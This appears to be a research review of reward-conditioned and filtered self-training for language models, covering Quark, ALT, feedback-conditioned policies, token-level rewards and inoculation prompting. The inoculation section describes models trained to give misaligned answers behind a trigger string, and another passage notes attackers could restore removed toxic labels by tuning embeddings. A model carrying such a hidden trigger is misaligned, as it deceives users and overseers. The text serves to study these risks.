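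A developer can also skip sorting and let a judge assign categories directly, as ALT did for dialogue. The categories then mean the same thing for every prompt, but some may contain more responses than others. ALT sampled 20 responses per prompt and tried to draw two from each of four categories, so that common categories would not crowd out rare ones.

### Tokens, numbers and phrases

Quark's new tokens don't indicate that the second-best group is closer to the best than to the worst, so the model has to learn this from the samples. By contrast, a phrase such as "slightly toxic" already has a meaning from pretraining.

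The ALT team used Quark's toxicity task to test whether this helps. They kept Quark's model, its main settings, including the quantiles over the whole pool, and its total amount of training, about a million samples. They replaced the tokens with "very toxic", "toxic", "medium toxic", "slightly toxic" and "nontoxic", followed by a separator token that marks where the prompt begins. For a fair comparison, they rescored text from Lu and colleagues' trained model with the same version of Perspective that they used for their own model's text in autumn 2023.

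| Label | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|
| New tokens (Quark) | 0.148 | 1.8% |
| Phrases (ALT) | 0.082 | 0.4% |

Perplexity was about the same, at 12.31 for ALT against the 12.47 that Lu and colleagues had reported. (Quark's toxicity of 0.148 is lower than the 0.196 of 2022 only because the scorer had changed.)

The ALT paper attributes the whole improvement to the phrases. But ALT's loss also includes an entropy bonus, which encourages the model to spread its probability over more tokens, and Quark's published loss does not. Unless Quark's training code included one anyway, the two runs differ in more than their labels. The ALT paper also reports 0.113 for ALT against 0.193 for Quark on prompts from a creative-writing collection. That comparison is weaker because Quark's 0.193 is identical to the older figure and may not have been rescored.

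With Quark, developers can erase the bad labels' embeddings before publication as a safeguard. They can't do this when the labels are phrases, because the model needs ordinary words like "toxic" elsewhere. But ordinary words let developers leave the vocabulary unchanged, which is why Cui and colleagues chose labels from "low" to "high".

Labels can also be numbers. The ALT team compared numbers with phrases in a dialogue experiment, using GPT-3.5 as the judge for both. GPT-3.5 sorted the responses of a 2.8-billion-parameter model into categories such as "Harmless and very helpful". One version of the training used these phrases as labels, and the other, adapted from SteerLM, converted each phrase into a string of scores such as "harmful:0,helpful:2". Training with phrases increased the number of harmless and very helpful responses by 49% and halved the number of harmful ones. The model trained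 with numbers became less harmful mainly by becoming less helpful, for example by refusing to answer.

### Free text as the label

A label from a short list can't explain why an answer got its reward. Luo and colleagues point out that a correct but redundant answer and a compact one full of typos might both get a reward of 0.8, though a reader would describe them very differently. If the label can be any text, the developer can put the reader's whole comment in front of the prompt.

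The ALT team tried this on summarisation, replacing the reward model with GPT-3.5, which wrote unrestricted feedback on every summary. After six rounds the summaries had changed a good deal but were no better. Their average reward was 2.82, compared with 2.89 before training and 3.58 after training with fixed phrases. The team suspects that the feedback was unreliable, because GPT-3.5 sometimes gave contradictory feedback on the same summary. It was more consistent when it had to choose from a fixed set.

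This explanation fits the Bayes formula. A comment $c$ changes the probability of a text $y$ by the factor $P(c \mid x, y) / P(c \mid x)$. If the judge is about as likely to praise a bad summary as a good one, this factor is close to 1 for both, and asking for praise has little effect. The team also mentions that small models may handle long feedback poorly, and its experiment can't separate the two causes.

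### The feedback-conditional policy

Luo and colleagues got free-text labels to work in September 2025, with a method that they call the feedback-conditional policy. They want to sample from $p(y \mid x, c^+)$, the distribution of answers that would earn a positive comment $c^+$. Reinforcement learning towards this target would require the probability that a reader writes exactly this comment about this answer, which nobody can compute for a human reader. Collecting comments is much easier. Luo and colleagues therefore minimise the KL divergence from the target distribution to the model, for which samples are enough. Since purely positive comments can be rare, they train on all comments, good and bad:

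$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_0(\cdot \mid x)}\, \mathbb{E}_{c \sim P(\cdot \mid x, y)} \big[ \log p_\theta(y \mid x, c) \big].$$

This is Quark's likelihood term with a comment in place of the label $r_k$, and it comes without the KL penalty.

Training starts with an offline stage. Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, writes eight answers to each problem. The developers discard problems where the answers are all right or all wrong, then pick one right and one wrong answer to each remaining problem. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, comments on both answers, first like a casual user and then like a professional reviewer, and adds a score. Qwen2.5-7B then trains on the answers, with the comments placed before the problems. Comments with high scores go into a list of positive feedback for later use.

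In the online stage, the developers draw a comment from this list for each problem, place it before the problem and sample four answers. GPT-5-nano writes a new comment on each answer, and the model trains on the answer with the new comment as its label. If the model was asked for a clear and correct solution but wrote a muddled one, it trains on that answer with a comment describing it as muddled. Unlike Quark, the method trains only on the current round's samples, so bad examples remain in the training data only while the model still produces them.

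The baselines were filtered self-training, which kept only correct answers, and GRPO with GPT-5-nano's scores as the reward. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks and on three tests of general reasoning.

| Training | Maths | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Filtered self-training | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback labels, offline stage only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
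| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Filtered self-training, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback labels, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

Most of the gain in maths comes from the online stage. After the offline stage, the labelled model trails the filtered one on both averages, which Luo and colleagues attribute to noise in the unfiltered data. After both stages, it is roughly level with GRPO in maths. The 0.3-point lead means little, because two of the five benchmarks are AIME competitions with 30 problems each, and solving one more problem in either would add 0.67 points to the average.

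Small changes to the online stage also shift the result by more than that. The ablation study's default setting, with 512 problems and one update per round, gave a maths average of 35.3%, about three points below GRPO. The 38.7% came from rounds of 2,048 problems with four updates each. Halving the training batch instead gave 37.7%. Feedback in the style of a casual user lowered the default result to 32.8%, still well above the base model. The method can therefore match GRPO once tuned, but the evidence that it generally does is weak because it comes from one base model and one source of feedback.

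Luo and colleagues selected offline answers for training by correctness and used scores to decide which comments counted as positive. This doesn't quite fit their description of the method as working without verifiers, conversion to scores or data filtering. Pairing a right answer with a wrong one also serves the same purpose as quantiles within each prompt. Every problem appears once with a better answer and once with a worse one, so the comment can't simply reflect how easy the problem is. Real users would rarely supply such balanced pairs, and how well the method would work on their comments remains an open question.

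The labels give control over the output. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the offline model solved 68.5% after a fully positive comment and 17.1% after a fully negative one. A comment that mentioned superfluous code raised the share of answers containing code from 22.7% to 74.3%. It also cut accuracy to 53.9%, although it called the answer correct. After the fully negative comment, which didn't mention code, 55.6% of answers contained code. Code and poor answers may have tended to occur together in the training data, and a free-text label also elicits features that usually accompany its words.

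Late in training, GRPO's scores from the judge, GPT-5-nano, kept rising above the labelled model's, while accuracy was similar. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that their method avoids gaming the judge. That is plausible, since nothing in their loss directly pushes the score up, but GRPO's higher scores didn't visibly reduce its accuracy.

Cui and colleagues also found that free text worked better, with one- or two-sentence critiques beating other forms of feedback by 2.6 points on average. Short quality labels still beat no labels. They labelled existing documents rather than the model's own samples, and their judge, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, followed a fixed rubric. Together with the ALT team's failure, this suggests that free text helps when the judge is consistent, though the three studies differ too much to prove it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026),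 a survey, warns that models trained on full critiques may learn to follow them even when they are wrong.

Feedback can also be used in training without becoming a label that the user sets. Critique fine-tuning reverses the prediction by training the model to write the comment, given the answer. When Luo and colleagues did this with brief comments from GPT-5-nano, the model's average maths score fell to 9.1%, far below the base model's. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) adds the same kind of prediction to reinforcement learning, so the reward still trains the answers themselves. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), the model writes a draft, receives feedback and writes a second version with the feedback in its input. Training then teaches the model to make the improvement without feedback. Users no longer have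 to supply a comment, but they also can't use one to ask for something different.

### Rewards for single tokens

Even a detailed comment applies to the whole text. The 2024 method for token-level feedback, TOLE, grades every token instead. A classifier estimates the probability that the text so far has the wanted attribute $a$, and the token's reward depends on how much it changed that estimate:

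$$r_t = \sigma\big(P(a \mid y_{\le t}) - P(a \mid y_{<t})\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a restaurant review praises the food and then turns to the service, and the word "bad" lowers the probability of a positive review from 0.8 to 0.4. That word gets a reward of about 0.40, while a word that changes nothing gets 0.50. A reward for the whole review would treat the praise and the complaint alike.

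TOLE weights each token's loss by its reward and never includes the reward in the model's input, so users have no label to choose. To stop the model from learning the classifier's quirks, TOLE divides the rewards into quantiles and adds random noise to each reward within its quantile, which blurs small differences in score but keeps large ones.

*Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* tested how often GPT-2 Large could continue negative prompts positively. It succeeded 69.4% of the time with TOLE, which uses token-level rewards, and 47.3% with Quark. TOLE led by only 1.4 to 2.3 points in the other three combinations of prompt and target sentiment, so its advantage was largest where the prompt was most opposed to the target. Average maximum toxicity was 0.206 with TOLE and 0.237 with Quark. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of token-level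 rewards, because TOLE trained a small add-on to the prompt while Quark trained all the model's weights.

Work from 2026 mostly adds token rewards to GRPO. *RELATE* (2026), a system for writing advertisements, scores risky wording and lack of variety token by token and adds the result to a score for the whole text. It keeps whole-text scores for goals that can't be reliably traced to single words. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) extracts token rewards from an existing model that grades reasoning steps, with no further training of that model, and reports higher accuracy than GRPO alone.

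Singh and colleagues question whether finer rewards are worth the extra computation. They cut each maths solution at five points, had the model finish it four times from each cut, and rewarded each segment according to how much it raised the share of correct endings. After equal numbers of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way was 1.5 points ahead of plain GRPO. But the extra endings made up 91% of the generated text. The model was 14.3 points behind GRPO when both generated the same number of tokens, and 7.8 points behind when both trained for the same time. Using one ending per cut narrowed these gaps to 6.8 and 2.2 points. The objection applies less to TOLE, whose classifier scores the unfinished text directly and needs no extra endings.

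## Keeping all the samples or only the best

The main alternative to reward-conditioned training is filtered self-training, which needs no labels. The developer discards the samples that scored badly, fine-tunes the model on the rest, then generates new samples and repeats the process.

### Sample, filter, fine-tune

Versions of the method differ mainly in which samples they keep. In STaR (2022), a model reasons through questions with known answers, and the developer fine-tunes it on the reasoning that ended in the right answer. RAFT (2023) draws several outputs for each prompt and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest, so the model learns to produce on its first attempt what best-of-n sampling would have picked. ReST (2023) draws one large batch and fine-tunes on it several times, raising the reward cut-off each time, before sampling again. Papers on reasoning often call the procedure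 rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which *UFT* (2025) describes as generating several chains of reasoning and fine-tuning on the one that leads to the correct answer.

Recent projects often use fine-tuning to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of systems that search for information and write reports, describes fine-tuning as a common warm-up that gives an agent basic skills. It lists two main ways to build the training data: copying from a stronger model, and repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own output. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, runs several rounds of fine-tuning on verified attempts and then switches to reinforcement learning to get past a plateau. The warm-up doesn't always help. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, it improved GRPO's results in general reasoning but made them slightly worse in maths.

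### Why imitating accepted samples raises the reward

The fine-tuning loss contains no reward, yet it pushes the expected reward up. The proof is short when the reward is 1 for an acceptable text and 0 for any other. The expected reward for a prompt $x$ is then the probability that the model writes something acceptable:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y:\; r(x,y)=1} p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Let $q(y)$ be the share of the accepted samples that are $y$. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ gives

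$$J(\theta) \ge \sum_{y} q(y)\, \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{q(y)},$$

with equality if the accepted samples include every acceptable text that the model can write. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

$$\log J(\theta) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + H(q).$$

Fine-tuning on the accepted samples maximises the first term on the right. The second, $H(q) = -\sum_y q(y) \log q(y)$, is the entropy of those samples and doesn't depend on the weights. Fine-tuning therefore raises a lower bound on the logarithm of the success rate.

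At the start of a round, the lower bound equals $\log J$. The model has just produced the samples, so with enough of them $q(y) = p_\theta(y \mid x)/J(\theta)$ for every acceptable text. The ratio inside the sum is then the same for all these texts, and both inequalities become equalities. If the lower bound rises from there, $\log J$ rises by at least as much.

In the four-output example from earlier, suppose the filter accepts only C and D, which the initial model generates 15% and 5% of the time. The accepted samples are then 75% C and 25% D.

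| Model | Probability of C | Probability of D | Success rate | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Partly trained | 45% | 10% | 55% | 54% |
| Fully trained | 75% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Almost always C | 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 29% |

In the last row, the floor is no longer informative. A model that writes C 90% of the time succeeds 90% of the time, so reinforcement learning on this reward could improve it only a little. The model scores far lower on the fine-tuning objective because it almost never writes D, which makes up a quarter of the accepted samples. Imitation trains a model to produce every accepted text in proportion to how often it appears, whereas a model can maximise a 0/1 reward by always writing the same accepted text.

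Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, derive a similar lower bound on $J$ itself, using the inequality $z \ge 1 + \log z$. Their version also covers graded rewards, which become weights on the samples. They point out that the bound loosens as the model moves away from whatever produced the data, and propose tightening it by importance weighting, which raises or lowers a sample's weight as the model in training becomes more or less likely to generate it.

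*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested a version in which the weight is the trained model's probability divided by the reference model's, clipped to between 0.2 and 1.8. For the model in the last row, C would get the maximum weight and D the minimum, so the pull back towards D would almost disappear. This makes the method more like reinforcement learning, so it presumably takes no account of variety either.

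Qin and Springenberg report that weighting beat ordinary fine-tuning on the same curated data and reached 66.7% on AIME 2024 (20 of 30 problems). *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* proposes a competing method and reports that it did better. Neither result is strong evidence, since each team was testing its own method.

A developer might also want to train on the rejected samples by lowering their probability. This is risky because $\log p$ has no lower limit, so the loss can keep improving while the model becomes unusable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that dropping the bad samples removes this danger, but without negative examples, the model stays closer to the distribution the samples came from and makes less progress before it needs new ones. With reward labels, the developer can keep every sample, and the loss stays bounded because training only raises probabilities.

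### What the labels add

In theory, training on the lower-labelled samples as well does not improve the best output. If the filter accepts exactly the texts that would have received the top label, training on all the labelled samples and training on only the filtered ones have the same target distribution for top-quality text, $q(y) = p(y \mid x, K)$. A network that fitted its data perfectly would write the same text when given the top label as it would after filtered training. Any difference must come from how a real network learns from a limited number of samples.

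In 2022, Lu and colleagues compared keeping all the samples with keeping only the best on the toxicity task, using GPT-2 Large. They ran best-quantile training twice, once with the top label still in the input and once with no label.

| Training | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All quantiles, labelled | 0.194 | 3.5% | 12.72 | 0.83 |
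| Best quantile only, with the top label | 0.115 | 1.4% | 21.92 | 0.66 |
| Best quantile only, no label | 0.263 | 14.6% | 14.19 | 0.77 |

The paper discusses only the middle row. Toxicity fell well below the default, but the writing got much worse, and the share of distinct two-word sequences dropped from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the texts in the best quantile.

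If the run that kept only the best samples used the default schedule, it drew each of the 17,000 texts in the top fifth of the first pool nearly four times before the next round of sampling. When all the samples are kept and labelled, only a fifth of the draws come from the top fifth, which is less than one draw per text. A model that has memorised its best samples will also tend to write them again, and because the copies score just as well, they go back into the top fifth.

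The bottom row of the table is ordinary filtered self-training, and the labelled method beats it on every measure. So the common reading of this experiment, that filtering lowers toxicity but makes the prose worse, holds only for the hybrid in the middle row.

It isn't obvious why the two best-quantile runs differ so much. A label that precedes every training text carries no information, so the runs should behave alike. Lu and colleagues take the difference as evidence that control codes are useful, but don't explain what causes it. Perhaps the network can easily store the change in the new token's embedding, which starts without any meaning. The gap in toxicity is too large to dismiss as noise, but it's hard to say more with one run per variant.

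By contrast, the maths experiments of Luo and colleagues slightly favour filtering. The filtered model led by 1.6 points after the offline stage, but nearly three quarters of that lead comes from AIME 2024, where it solved fewer than two extra problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the scores were 69.2% and 68.7%. It seems that a developer could keep wrong answers in the training data without making the model much less accurate. The comparison covers only one round, because Luo and colleagues then trained the labelled model with further online rounds but switched the filtered model to GRPO. Their results therefore don't show which method would do better over repeated rounds.

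Training on filtered samples takes less compute. With five quantiles, filtering keeps a fifth of the text, and sampling and scoring take the same compute either way. The model's input format doesn't change, and users get the improved behaviour without asking for it. However, if every sample for a prompt fails, filtering leaves nothing to train on for that prompt, whereas a labelled model can still learn what failure looks like there.

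### Bad text on request

One objection to keeping bad samples is that the model learns to produce bad text on request. Luo and colleagues' labelled model scored 17.1% on MATH500 after a fully negative comment, far below the base model's 63.8%, and its answers were more than twice as long as after a positive comment. When Luo and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat version of the same base model, to expect the same negative comment, it solved 77.4% of the problems, about as many as when it was told to expect praise. The ability to answer badly on request therefore appears to come from the labelled training.

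This matters little for maths, but with toxic text it's a reason to hesitate before publishing the weights. Lu and colleagues expect that erasing the embeddings of the low-reward tokens would be a useful safeguard, because the labels correlate strongly with toxicity, but they don't report testing a model with those embeddings erased.

Erasing an embedding looks like weak protection against anyone who holds the weights, because it deletes one vector and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Lu and colleagues compare reward tokens to learned prompts, which developers tune to make a fixed model perform a task. An attacker with a few hundred toxic texts could presumably tune a replacement vector in the same way. Lu and colleagues also argue that bad actors can already adapt language models without this method. That was a fair argument for GPT-2, which produces insults unprompted, but it is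 weaker for a model whose developers worked hard to remove that behaviour.

#### Inoculation prompting

Since 2025, researchers have also attached instructions to training data that contain an unwanted trait, so that the trait stays tied to the instruction. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered ordinary questions in English, though often still in capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model's behaviour everywhere.

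Another of their experiments is closer to training with reward labels. Half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish half included the instruction. When tested without the instruction, the model reliably answered in French. Developers hope Quark's lowest reward label will work the same way, so that the model trains on bad samples but imitates them only when given that label.

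The instruction's meaning mattered a great deal when every example included it. Tan and colleagues tried to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as insecure code, becomes harmful in unrelated conversations. Instructions that described the model as malicious or mentioned errors in the code worked, but a meaningless trigger string did not.

The same paper also describes a model trained on 6,000 insecure programs behind a trigger string and 6,000 secure ones without it. The model gave misaligned answers when the string was present and aligned ones otherwise. A token that starts without meaning, as Quark's do, can evidently separate good behaviour from bad if the data contain both, but if all the data are bad, the label must already mean something to the model.

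A second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), subtitled *Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment*, reports that the more strongly an instruction brings out the unwanted trait before training, the less of the trait remains afterwards. A developer can therefore compare candidate instructions without training runs. Finding a good one may take some effort, because models trained to refuse harmful requests resist such instructions. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the initial instructions often failed to produce bad medical advice, and the best of ten rewordings was an instruction to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

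#### How well the behaviour stays behind the label

Inoculation works less well than the toy examples suggest. Tan and colleagues found that several other system prompts still brought out misaligned behaviour in their inoculated models. One was "You write insecure code", which they had never used in training and which doesn't ask for general malice. If similar wording also triggers the behaviour, erasing the exact label removes only one way to trigger it.

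Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, looked for a better way to confine the unwanted trait. They tested models from 7 to 70 billion parameters on six pairs of wanted and unwanted traits, such as French with capital letters, or conditional decision support with dangerous medical advice. In their main comparison, 95% of the training examples were mixed, showing both traits, and 5% were clean, showing only the wanted one. They added the instruction requesting the unwanted trait to the mixed examples only, gave the clean ones a variety of unrelated prompts, and repeated the clean ones until they made up a quarter of the training. The unwanted trait then appeared less under prompts that didn't request it in all six pairs, and the models kept more of the wanted trait on average.

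When the team mislabelled mixed examples as clean, leakage rose substantially, but mislabelling clean examples as bad made little difference. This suggests using a strict standard for the top label in a reward-labelled loop, which Quark's fixed-size quantiles don't allow.

In their experiments, a model fine-tuned only on clean examples leaked less than the inoculated one when it had as many clean examples as the other runs had examples in total. With only the 5% subset, filtered training kept far less of the wanted trait. Longer training on that subset recovered some of it, but the responses deteriorated so much that in some setups many failed a basic validity check. Quark's prose deteriorated similarly when it trained on the best quantile alone. Filtering is therefore the safer choice unless good samples are scarce, in which case labels become attractive.

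After this improved training, the model still showed the unwanted trait when someone explicitly asked for it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues then tried replacing some of the bad examples behind the instruction with clean ones. This weakened the response roughly in proportion, so replacing half left about half of the effect. They also trained the model to show the trait only when the instruction came with a particular password. The model showed it much less when the password was wrong or slightly altered.

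A company that runs the model on its own servers could delete the password from users' requests before they reach the model. This is similar to erasing Quark's tokens, but it works only if the company keeps the weights private, because anyone who downloads the model controls its input and can fine-tune it. When the weights are public, leaving the bad samples out of training is still more cautious, though it can't remove what the model learned in pretraining.

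### What repeated rounds do to variety

Both methods resample from a model that has already trained on its own best samples. With a fixed 0/1 filter and a perfect fit, a second round would change nothing, because every sample from the first trained model would already pass. More rounds can help because the model may generalise to prompts on which it previously had no accepted samples, or because the developer may make the filter stricter. A stricter filter narrows the range of acceptable texts by design.

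Variety is also lost by chance. Suppose the developer keeps $n$ accepted samples per prompt, the model learns to reproduce exactly those, and the next round samples from that model. The probability that two outputs for the same prompt differ is then multiplied, on average, by $1 - 1/n$ each round. With four samples per prompt, only 24% of the original variety is left after five rounds, even if the filter rejects nothing. The loss is slower in a real network, which spreads some probability over similar texts, but a good solution missing from one round's samples may still never appear again.

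Noise in the filter makes this worse. If a text $y$ passes with probability $a(y)$, as it may with a human or language-model judge, then with plenty of samples the distribution after $m$ rounds is

$$p_m(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, a(y)^m.$$

If two answers start out equally common, but one passes 60% of the time and the other 50%, the first will be about six times as common as the second after ten rounds. Under the formula, the model amplifies the judge's slight preference whether or not that preference is sensible.

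Recent measurements on reasoning show that self-training can make a model more accurate without widening the range of problems it solves. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on its own correct solutions to school maths problems and tested it on six harder benchmarks. With the STaR procedure, the share of problems it solved in a single attempt rose from 11.1% to 13.0%. The share it solved at least once in 64 attempts barely changed, from 46.30% to 46.32%, and fell on four of the six benchmarks. RRV and colleagues suspect that the accepted solutions mostly repeated a few similar lines of reasoning.

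They instead built variety into the samples. They prompted the model with problem-solving strategies from the mathematician George Pólya, such as working backwards, and drew 128 candidates for each problem and strategy. A checker removed the wrong answers, and a reward model picked the remaining solution that best followed the strategy. With 64 solutions per problem, single-attempt accuracy reached only 11.5%, below STaR. After a further stage of GRPO, however, the models trained on varied solutions beat those trained with GRPO alone by 2.3% to 6.6% at 64 attempts, depending on the benchmark, and also beat STaR followed by GRPO.

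RRV and colleagues explain this by the size of a single reinforcement learning update. If a model gives its most likely next token a probability of $1 - \epsilon$, reinforcing that token changes its probability by an amount proportional to $\epsilon^2$. If the model divides its probability evenly among $N$ tokens, the change is proportional to $\frac{1}{N}\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)$. The factor is 0.0001 when the most likely token has a probability of 0.99, and 0.25 when two tokens each have a probability of 0.5. A model that filtered training has made overconfident is therefore hard to change with later reinforcement learning, for better or worse.

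#### KEST and other remedies

In controllable text generation, Feng, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *KEST*, had already described the problem. They trained a generator to write text for a given label, such as a positive film review, from a small set of labelled examples, unlabelled reviews and text that the generator wrote itself. Nothing filtered the self-written text by reward. They show that ordinary self-training then minimises

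$$(1 - \alpha)\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P_\theta) + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(P_{\theta'} \,\|\, P_\theta),$$

where $Q$ is the real distribution of texts and labels, $P_{\theta'}$ is the model from the previous round and $\alpha$ is the share of self-written text. The second term becomes very large wherever the old model often wrote something that the new one would rarely write. The new model therefore keeps covering its predecessor's habits instead of exploring real text. Feng and colleagues blame this for increasingly uniform output. Strictly, the formula explains why the model stays put, not why it narrows, since a perfect copy of the old model would be just as varied. The narrowing needs something extra, such as the accidental losses described above.

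KEST replaces the likelihood loss on self-written text with a comparison of whole sets of texts. A kernel $k$ measures how similar two texts are, from near 0 for very different ones to 1 for identical ones:

$$k(a, b) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert a - b \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The loss is the average similarity among the new model's own texts, minus twice their average similarity to the old model's texts. The first term encourages the new texts to differ from each other, and the second keeps them similar to the old model's texts without requiring any particular sentence.

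KEST also speeds up each round by masking some words of an existing text and filling all the gaps at once. For each gap, it keeps a probability-weighted blend of candidate words instead of choosing one. Feng and colleagues tested KEST on UniLM, a small 2019 model, and report better control over sentiment, topic and toxicity than strong baselines, with similar fluency and diversity.

*CUA-Master* uses a cruder safeguard. It starts each round of fine-tuning from the same base checkpoint and trains on every verified attempt collected so far, so errors in the weights can't accumulate across rounds and early solutions stay in the data. Quark also keeps old samples in its pool, but it carries its weights over between rounds, and only the KL penalty limits their drift from the initial model.

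#### Praise for brevity

Luo and colleagues report the clearest case of a runaway feedback loop. In their online stage, some of the positive comments praised the answer for being concise. When the comments used to condition the model's sampling included these, its answers got shorter on average as training went on, and the loss became unstable.

Their explanation is a feedback loop. A request for a concise answer produces a short one, the judge calls it concise, and training associates the word with that shorter length, which is where the next request starts. This is the formula for repeated filtering again, with $a(y)$ as the chance that the judge calls answer $y$ concise. If shorter answers are even slightly more likely to be called concise, every round multiplies their advantage. The method trains only on the current round's samples, so older, longer answers don't slow the process.

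Luo and colleagues fixed this by removing comments about length from the list that the model is conditioned on when it samples. Answers then grew steadily longer, as they do under GRPO. This suits maths, where long chains of reasoning tend to help. But the fix depended on someone noticing the problem, and length is about the easiest property of a text to monitor. A judge that habitually praises bullet points or a confident tone could start the same process, and average accuracy might not reveal it.

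## Choosing what to ask for when generating

Using a labelled model requires choosing a label to put in front of the prompt. With a single goal, the top label is the obvious choice, but it works only if the training data included outputs with that label for similar prompts. With several goals, users may not know which combination of scores the model can reach, or may want one that is rare in the training data.

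### When asking for the top label works

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, studied agents that learn from recorded behaviour, such as the Decision Transformer. They proved that such an agent earns roughly the reward that the operator requests, under three conditions:

- Coverage: from every starting point, the recorded behaviour earned the requested reward with a probability of at least $\alpha$.
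- Near-determinism: an action leads to its usual reward and its usual next situation, except with a probability of at most $\epsilon$.
- Consistency: after each step, the operator subtracts the reward just earned from the request.

With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the average reward $J$ then falls short of the request $f$ by at most

$$f - J \le \epsilon \left( \frac{1}{\alpha} + 2 \right) H^2,$$

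where $H$ is the number of steps and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1.

When one finished output receives one score, the whole continuation can count as a single action, so $H = 1$. Consistency then holds automatically, because no reward arrives along the way. Writing is also deterministic, since adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text. That leaves coverage and the reliability of the score, which interact. Suppose 5% of a judge's scores are flukes. If 20% of a prompt's samples have the top label, at most a quarter of those are flukes, and the bound on the shortfall is 0.35. If only 1% have the top label, all of those could be flukes, and the bound is 5.1, which is useless because the score can't exceed 1.

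A classifier that always gives the same text the same score has an $\epsilon$ of zero, so in theory any coverage above zero is enough. With limited data, though, coverage matters even for a perfectly reliable scorer. For single-score text, and prompts like those in training, the second theorem of Brandfonbrener and colleagues limits the loss from an imperfect fit to

$$\frac{\sqrt{2L}}{\alpha},$$

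where $L$ is the KL divergence of the model from the data, averaged over the labels as often as they occur. An average error of 0.005 allows a loss of up to 0.5 when $\alpha$ is 0.2, and of up to 10 when it is 0.01. A label that is rare for a prompt contributes little to the training loss, so the model can fit the data well on average and still be badly wrong under that label. These are worst cases, since a network can also learn about good outputs from mediocre ones. Ranking each prompt's samples separately, as ALT did, secures a coverage of $1/K$ for every training prompt.

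*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* drops the consistency condition. At every step, its method asks for the highest remaining reward that the data contain from the current situation. In one example, three recorded runs earn 80, 81 and 75. A consistent request can earn 81 at best. Taking the first action of that run and then switching to a different one earns more, although that sequence was never recorded. The paper proves that a policy with requests updated this way always does at least as well as one with a consistent request.

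This gain comes from combining parts of different runs that pass through the same situation. In a single reply, the situation is the entire text so far, so replies that open differently never reach the same situation and have no parts to combine. The idea is still useful for choosing the label at the start, since the best label in the data may differ between prompts. The 2025 paper estimates the best available reward with quantile regression or a closely related method. A developer could similarly train a small predictor of the best label that a prompt's samples usually reach, and request that label instead of the top one. For prompts that rarely lead to top-labelled text, the request would then at least match text the model has been trained on.

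### Scores that are partly luck

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also constructed cases in which noise makes the agent choose the worse action. In a version for text, a prompt has two possible answers, equally common in the data. A careful answer always scores 0.9, while a wild guess scores 1 10% of the time and 0 otherwise. Every sample with a score of 1 is a guess, so a model that has learned the data perfectly will always guess when asked for a 1, and will average 0.1 when it could have scored 0.9.

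Quantile labels reduce this problem. The lucky guesses are 5% of the pool, so the top fifth of the samples contains all of them, and the rest of that fifth is careful answers. Under the top label, the model is careful three times out of four and earns 0.70. With two groups it would earn 0.82, but with twenty groups, the top one would again consist entirely of guesses. Fine-grained labels, which lowered toxicity for Lu and colleagues, are therefore harmful when the scorer is erratic.

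Sometimes no label reliably produces good answers. Suppose a judge can only pass or fail an answer. Good answers make up 10% of the data and pass 90% of the time, while bad answers make up the rest and pass 10% of the time. Good and bad answers are then equally common among the passes, so asking for a pass gives a good answer half the time. An agent with a fixed dataset can't do better than this. A developer who can sample again under the "pass" label starts the next round with 50% good answers and ends it with 90%, if the old samples are discarded.

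Most scoring noise is less dramatic, and a standard calculation shows its effect. Let each text have a true quality $q$, and let the scorer report $s = q + n$, where the noise $n$ is independent of $q$. If both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the best estimate of the true quality is half the score:

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{s}{2}.$$

The top fifth of texts by score have an average score of 1.98 but an average true quality of 0.99. The developer selected some texts because they were good and others because noise raised their scores, and that increase doesn't carry over to new outputs. Averaging three independent scores for each text recovers about half of the quality lost to noise.

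| Share of samples with the top label | Average score | True quality | True quality, three scores averaged | True quality, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
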